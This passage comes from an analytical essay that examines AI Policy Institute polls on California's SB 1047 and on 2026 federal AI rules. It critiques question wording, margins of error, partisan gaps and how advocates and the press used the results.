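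AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* does not explain how the two men divided the drafting or settled disagreements, but their collaboration visibly changed the wording. The "fear mongering" line disappeared, the description mentioned audits and lawsuits, and the main objection became the one about open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Critics feared that companies would stop releasing such models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that many critics expected the bill to damage open development, while Wiener argued that his amendments had dealt with the problem.

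Voters still supported the bill by 62% to 25%, including 53% of Republicans. This is the best single estimate of the four because a critic had approved the question. But the poll tested Ball's arguments against the bill and not the Chamber's, since the first question did not mention jobs or companies leaving the state. The supporters' argument also came last.

AIPI published no comment from Ball with the results. After the veto he wrote an essay, which Astral Codex Ten quoted at length, urging AI safety campaigners not to join forces with unions and other critics of technology. He conceded that "given public sentiment about AI" such an alliance might be "the path of least resistance". He seems to have accepted that the public was wary of AI without seeing that as a reason to support the bill. On the podcast he objected to the bill's text, raising questions that a poll cannot settle. He thought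 nobody knew what "reasonable care" would mean for such a new technology, or when a model had "materially enabled" a disaster.

Later questions in the joint poll gave respondents more to consider, and the supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 15.

| Question | Supporters' side | Opponents' side | Unsure | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose, after short arguments | 62% | 25% | 13% | 68% | 53% |
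| Whose arguments they agree with, after fuller ones | 54% | 28% | 18% | 61% | 46% |
| Which side they take, with endorsers named | 48% | 33% | 19% | 50% | 47% |

The fuller case against the bill included the arguments that lawmakers should focus on current harms and that the national government should handle long-term risks. In the last of these questions, respondents learned that the supporters included Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a large union. The opponents included the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed and many AI startups.

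The decline may reflect differences between the three questions, rather than arguments and endorsements changing 14% of voters' minds. Someone can support a bill, for example, without siding with its backers. AIPI's July poll suggests that the form of a question can affect the results a good deal. In that poll, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it. Respondents saw no new argument against the bill between those two questions, only descriptions of its parts and the original arguments again.

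But in July the people who stopped supporting the bill became unsure, and opposition also fell, from 20% to 15%. In September opposition rose by eight points, which looks more like persuasion. The party figures also fit a response to familiar names. Democrats' support fell by 11 points when they learned that Pelosi and Breed opposed the bill, while Republicans' support barely moved. AIPI did not limit the names to a random half of the sample, so their effect cannot be separated from that of the arguments shown with them.

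Support for SB 1047 was thus broad but not firm. A campaign featuring well-known opponents could probably have reduced it further, though supporters outnumbered opponents by a wide margin even on the joint poll's least favourable question.

The joint poll also helps explain a result that seemed to favour the Chamber. Bold Decision found that voters thought AI safety was better handled at the federal level than by the state, by 51% to 25%. AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress did nothing, and 47% wanted California to take the lead, against 34% who wanted only federal rules. Many people apparently preferred a national law but would accept a Californian one if there were no national law.

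### Did support rise over the summer?

The Guardian article stated that support for the bill "rose over time". AIPI's main figure went from 59% in July to 65% in early August. To find the margin of error for a change between two separate polls, one squares their margins, adds them and takes the square root:

√(5.2² + 4.9²) ≈ 7.1 points

A six-point rise is within that margin, so chance alone could explain it. Opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, so the supporters' lead barely changed, from 39 points in July to 40 in August.

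The share who were unsure did change, falling from 22% to 10%. Support for several parts of the bill rose by nine or ten points. Both changes were larger than chance would normally produce. News coverage may have helped people make up their minds, or the August sample may have contained more people who like to give an answer. Two polls of different people cannot show which explanation is right.

AIPI reported 70% support in another poll later that month. The 11-point rise since July is too large to be explained by sampling error alone, but the same doubt about who was in the samples applies. The joint poll in September, which asked a different question, found 62% support, between the two earlier results.

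### Who used the polls, and the veto

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, released AIPI's July poll on its website. In the institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), director Anthony Aguirre argued that the poll showed opponents' efforts to discredit the bill had achieved little.

When the bill reached the floor, Senator Scott Wiener's office cited "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in public polling and said tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support it. In AIPI's July poll, 64% of tech workers favoured the bill, five points more than in the whole sample. That difference is smaller than the margin of error for all 1,000 respondents, and the margin for tech workers alone would be wider. The poll therefore supports the claim that tech workers backed the bill, but not that they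 were more likely to back it than the general public.

Campaigners also dropped details when they repeated the numbers. *Help spread the word!*, an appeal for influencers to post videos for the bill, described the 80% of registered voters who wanted Newsom to sign as "80% of Americans" supporting the bill. Fortune (2024) cited the same survey in its report on the veto.

AIPI put pressure on Newsom directly by announcing its late August poll with the finding that voters would blame him for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed the bill. By the end of August, both chambers of the legislature had passed the bill by about three to one.

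Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, and that covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The Guardian article instead pointed to lobbying by AI companies and to Pelosi's opposition. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources who had supported the bill, named the investor Ron Conway, a major donor to Newsom. Both accounts come from the bill's supporters and do not establish what persuaded him.

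Senator Scott Wiener's office again cited the polls in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, and Olle called the veto a "dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action". AIPI had based its strategy on the idea that politicians follow large majorities. Every poll that gave both sides' arguments found majority support for the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

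AIPI's own July poll contains a likely reason for Newsom's veto. If their state representative supported SB 1047, 38% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for that person and 16% less likely, but 47% said it would make no difference. People also tend to overstate how much an issue will affect their vote when a pollster has just spent several minutes on it. Newsom could expect few voters to punish him for a veto, while the companies and donors who opposed the bill cared about it a great deal.

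There is also no good evidence that the polls persuaded the legislature. The state Senate passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May, before AIPI's first poll on the bill. The polls may have helped to keep attention on the issue after the veto. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener that requires large AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

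## The 2026 polls on federal AI rules

After SB 1047, the debate over AI law moved to Washington, where the first major dispute was over preemption, meaning federal law that stops states from making their own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by a vote of 99 to 1, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. That December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Congress had passed no federal safety rules to replace them, and in 2026 AIPI polled voters on what such rules should contain.

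AIPI began in January with a survey of 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts, each in a different state, from California to New Jersey. In February it surveyed 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races: Alaska, Georgia, Iowa, Maine, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina and Ohio. In the districts, 81% preferred "regulatory guardrails" on AI and 8% preferred no regulation. In the states, the split was 81% to 6%. AIPI released both results together, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, its sister lobbying group, concluded in the release that "we need AI legislation now". The release gave only combined figures, so members of Congress could not use it to find out what voters in their own districts thought.

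AIPI then polled 1,007 likely voters nationwide on 10 and 11 June and published the results as *The AI Safety Majority*. Several questions concerned current federal proposals, including export controls on AI technology, a bill to require safety tests before release, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and permanent legal status for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing office.

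The poll's main subject was whether the government should review the most powerful models before companies release them. On 2 June, Trump signed an order allowing federal experts to examine such models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Eight days after the signing, AIPI still told respondents that White House officials were "considering" an order on safety review, probably because it had written the question earlier.

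Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had released a joint framework for federal AI law in the first week of June, and Trahan hoped for action within the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). None of AIPI's questions mentioned the framework.

### Standards, a ban or nothing

At the centre of the June poll were three policies, which AIPI presented two at a time:

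- **No regulation:** developers would face no new rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- **Mandatory standards:** developers would have to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as AI helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.
- **A temporary ban:** nobody could build systems more powerful than today's until research had shown them to be safe.

AIPI had used the same pairings in January (AI Policy Institute, *Generic Toplines*, 2026) and similar ones in its January 2025 poll for Transformer.

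| Pairing | January 2025, national | January 2026, House districts | June 2026, national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards against no regulation | 73% to 7% | 81% to 8% | 78% to 8% |
| Standards against a ban | 58% to 20% | 64% to 22% | 66% to 21% |
| A ban against no regulation | 48% to 18% | 62% to 20% | 63% to 17% |

Across the three pairings, voters as a group ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last, and standards beat both alternatives easily. A single forced choice can mislead because support for an option depends on what it is paired with. A ban had 63% support against no regulation but 21% against standards.

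The same people answered all three questions, so the totals set a minimum for how many wanted a ban only as a fallback. At least 29% of voters (63 + 66 − 100) chose both the ban over no regulation and standards over the ban. The figure could be as high as 42% if everyone who preferred the ban to standards also preferred it to no regulation. AIPI's report correctly described support for the ban as more a rejection of no regulation than a call for prohibition.

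The share of respondents who prefer a ban to no regulation has grown by 15 points since January 2025, far more than chance would produce in two samples of this size. The share who prefer no regulation hardly changed, so the growth came from people who had been unsure.

The pairings left out voluntary testing, which was the government's policy in June. AIPI asked about that separately, and 65% preferred required review while 22% preferred voluntary review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that campaigns for AI rules, offered voters all three levels at once in a May poll. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported that 71% of Republicans chose mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% no testing. So a middle option reduces support for mandatory testing much less than it reduced support for slowing AI down in 2023.

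In a Vanderbilt University poll from March, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). AIPI's figures on standards were higher, at 77% and 82%. One likely reason is that Vanderbilt's question was plainer, while AIPI's said the rules would prevent bioweapons and loss of control.

### Data centres

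AIPI used the same three-way design to ask about data centres, the large buildings that house the computers that run AI. Voters preferred banning new ones in their community to allowing them with no AI rules, by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was to allow them with AI "guardrails", support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% would allow them.

AIPI overstated support for data centres with guardrails in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). It announced "majority support" for them and wrote that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept one locally. Those party figures come from a question that offered only a regulated or an unregulated data centre, with no option to refuse both. When voters could refuse, Democrats split 44% to 44%, and Republicans accepted the regulated version by 54% to 29%.

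More people also objected when asked directly. In a survey from mid-June to mid-July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in the spring. AIPI's guardrails covered AI safety and worker retraining, but not electricity bills or water, two common complaints about data centres.

### Did the questions include the other side?

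AIPI wrote in its June report that most policy items were forced choices with "each option paired against its strongest objection". But according to the full wording in its toplines, the headline question, on standards or no regulation, included no objection to standards. It did not mention that rules might cost money, delay useful products or help China, and it gave no reason to choose "no regulation". The 78% is therefore the share who want safeguards against bioweapons when given no argument against them.

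By that point in the survey, respondents had also read repeatedly about cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control. This probably had little effect on their answers, because the January questionnaire had far fewer such warnings before the same question, and support for standards was slightly higher then.

The 86% who wanted an "off switch" come from a weaker kind of question. AIPI showed respondents three statements and asked whether they agreed:

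- There should be a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (86% agreed, 6% disagreed).
- There is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI as it grows more powerful, and Congress should ensure that somebody addresses it (84% to 7%).
- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it (82% to 8%).

Acquiescence bias inflates agreement with statements like these. The second also states the risk as fact before asking what Congress should do about it. A person who doubts the risk but wants Congress to look into it has no accurate answer to give. AIPI conceded that the off-switch question did not specify a mechanism. An off switch could mean anything from a power cable to government control over the chips, and some versions would be far more contentious than others.

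Other pollsters have since found similarly high support on related questions. In a September survey by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. AIPI is evidently right that people like the idea of control, but its poll does not show how much they would give up for it.

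Eight of the June questions did describe a proposal and then give an argument from each side, with the opponents' argument last.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Democrats in support | Republicans in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
| Cybersecurity rules for developers | 70% | 14% | 65% | 71% |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | 69% | 14% | 68% | 70% |
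| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
| Export controls on AI | 64% | 16% | 61% | 72% |
| Permanent legal status for CAISI | 64% | 17% | 67% | 66% |
| Government national-security testing | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% | 55% | 49% |

Average support for the eight proposals is about 65%, roughly 20 points lower than for the three statements on control. Part of that gap may be due to differences in subject, such as between a whistleblower law and an off switch. Still, these are the poll's most useful figures for lawmakers, and every proposal has at least twice as many supporters as opponents.

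The University of Maryland (2025), which does not share AIPI's stake in the answer, reached a similar result. Its researchers surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals then before Congress.

International standards are the least popular item and the one where wording matters most. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, and they split 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. AIPI asked only whether people supported or opposed international standards, and Democrats and Republicans were six points apart.

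### Experiments and party gaps

AIPI wrote that it had tested several topics in June with split-sample experiments, which give different groups different versions of a question, as YouGov did with the six-month pause. The published toplines show no sign of these experiments. They give the number of respondents when only some received a question, as with the 823 who said how they had voted in 2024, but they give no such number for any policy question. This suggests that everyone answered all the policy questions.

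If so, respondents saw several questions about government review in a row and may have tried to keep their answers consistent. AIPI presented the range from 59% to 78% as the effect of eight "framings", but the questions also differed in substance, since the lowest figure is for national-security testing and the highest is for mandatory standards. AIPI added a fair summary in the web version of the report: "The size of the oversight majority depends on the question."

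AIPI claimed more agreement between the parties than its data showed. It wrote in one heading that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but a chart in the same report shows Republican support for government-led safety standards at 61%. AIPI also called partisan differences "negligible" and gave the widest gap as 11 points, on export controls, but the toplines include several wider gaps. Given a choice between a ban and no regulation, for example, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points.

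The poll had about 340 respondents from each party, so the margin of error on a difference between the parties is roughly ten points. They differed by five points on the off switch, but the true gap could easily be zero, or more than ten. The poll does show that majorities of Republicans support most of these rules, which is more useful for a Republican Congress to know.

### Should states make their own rules?

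AIPI asked about preemption three times in 2026, and the answers depended heavily on the options.

| Question | States may make their own rules | States may act until Congress does | States may not | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, first version | 52% | not offered | 33% | 15% |
| January, second version | 49% | not offered | 37% | 14% |
| June | 20% | 50% | 16% | 14% |

In the second January version, the argument against state rules was that only the federal government should regulate AI and that federal law should override state law. This wording presented preemption as a choice of regulator, whereas the first version had presented it only as a ban on state action. Republicans favoured state rules by 45% to 41% in the first version and federal control by 45% to 42% in the second. Both leads are too small to be certain, but they show that Republicans were almost evenly divided.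 AIPI mentioned neither result in its release on the battleground surveys.

In June AIPI added a middle option, and half of respondents chose it. Each of the two original positions lost roughly half of its support or more. Some of the change could be because the January poll covered ten House districts and the June poll covered the whole country. Support for export controls rose from 50% to 64% between the same two polls on an identically worded question, so differences of that size can arise without a change in wording. But results on most repeated questions changed by five points or less, and a new middle option would draw support from both sides, as happened here.

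AIPI added the 50% to the 20% and summarised the June result as 70% wanting states to keep some authority. Adding the 50% to the 16% is equally correct and gives 66% who would have state authority end once Congress passes a law. The poll is strong evidence that the public opposes a bare ban on state laws, but weak evidence that it opposes a federal law that sets safety rules and replaces state ones.

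Polls on actual preemption proposals found clear opposition, though they too came from organisations that took a side. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* covered a 2025 survey of 1,022 voters that the children's media charity ran with the pollster Echelon Insights. In it, 59% opposed the ten-year ban in the budget bill, including Republicans by 50% to 31%, while 73% wanted both states and the federal government to regulate AI, compared with the 49% who chose a similar position in AIPI's second January question. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank that supports AI safeguards, cited its own poll under the title "Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1", referring to the annual defence bill to which supporters had hoped to attach preemption.

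### Chip exports and AIPI's later positions

A week after the national survey, AIPI polled 1,023 likely voters on three bills to keep advanced AI chips from China and other rivals. According to AIPI's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), 66% supported the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress more oversight of chip exports. Support was 63% for the MATCH Act, which would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and 60% for the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters add security checks. No more than 15% opposed any one bill.

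Colson said that voters supported export controls "regardless of political party", but support was clearly stronger among Republicans, who backed the MATCH Act by 18 points more than Democrats did. In one of the poll's broader findings, 64% wanted to restrict chip sales "when national security requires it". That condition assumes the restriction is needed, which made the result close to guaranteed.

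This appears to be the last poll that AIPI published before December 2026. On its home page in November, AIPI favoured oversight of computing infrastructure and safety evaluation before release, but did not endorse a particular bill.

### Coverage and influence

News organisations covered the June poll widely on 29 June. Most led with the 68% who wanted a formal government review of advanced models before release, rather than the off switch. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a reprint from USA Today, reported the figure alongside Trump's voluntary order but did not mention that the question compared AI models to new drugs and offered "light-touch oversight" as the alternative. The omission did little harm, because AIPI found 65% support when it asked without the drug comparison.

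Other outlets added errors or repeated AIPI's framing. 720 The Voice's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026), a radio network item tagged "ai-assisted", described the poll as evidence that Republicans had become less sceptical of regulation. AIPI's figures show no such shift that year, with 78% of Republicans choosing standards over no regulation in January and 77% in June. Cawley's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026), written for business readers, reproduced AIPI's list of small gaps between the parties. Advocacy groups in Washington also use AIPI's polls. Public Citizen, a consumer group, includes a 2024 AIPI survey in its collection of polls on AI regulation.

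None of these three news stories names a lawmaker or official who used the June results. This is limited evidence that the poll had no influence, since congressional staff can read a polling memo without mentioning it in public, and AIPI reports private meetings with policymakers. Even a public citation would not establish influence, because a politician who quotes a poll may have already decided. Better evidence would be a politician who changed position after seeing the results, or a bill that changed to match them.

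The main federal decisions of the period have other likely explanations. Before the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state laws, 17 Republican governors and many state officials of both parties had opposed it. Trump then moved against state laws anyway. His June 2026 order brought him closer to AIPI's position, but Davis Wright Tremaine said it was meant to address cybersecurity risks from advanced models. He kept the reviews voluntary, although AIPI had found 81% support for mandatory standards that winter. PBS reported that he had postponed an earlier signing because he feared a similar policy could make America lose its technological lead.

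Events seem to have moved senators more than polls did. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cited a September report that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. People who knew of the talks said the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic was the main reason for them. Two weeks later, in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, Nix (2026) found that lawmakers were under growing pressure to act but couldn't agree on what to do.

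AIPI's polls are least helpful on that disagreement. They show that voters prefer rules to no rules, which few people in those talks disputed. They also show that 74% expect AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect this without making AI a priority themselves. A week before AIPI's June survey, only 6% of voters put AI among their own top two issues, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).
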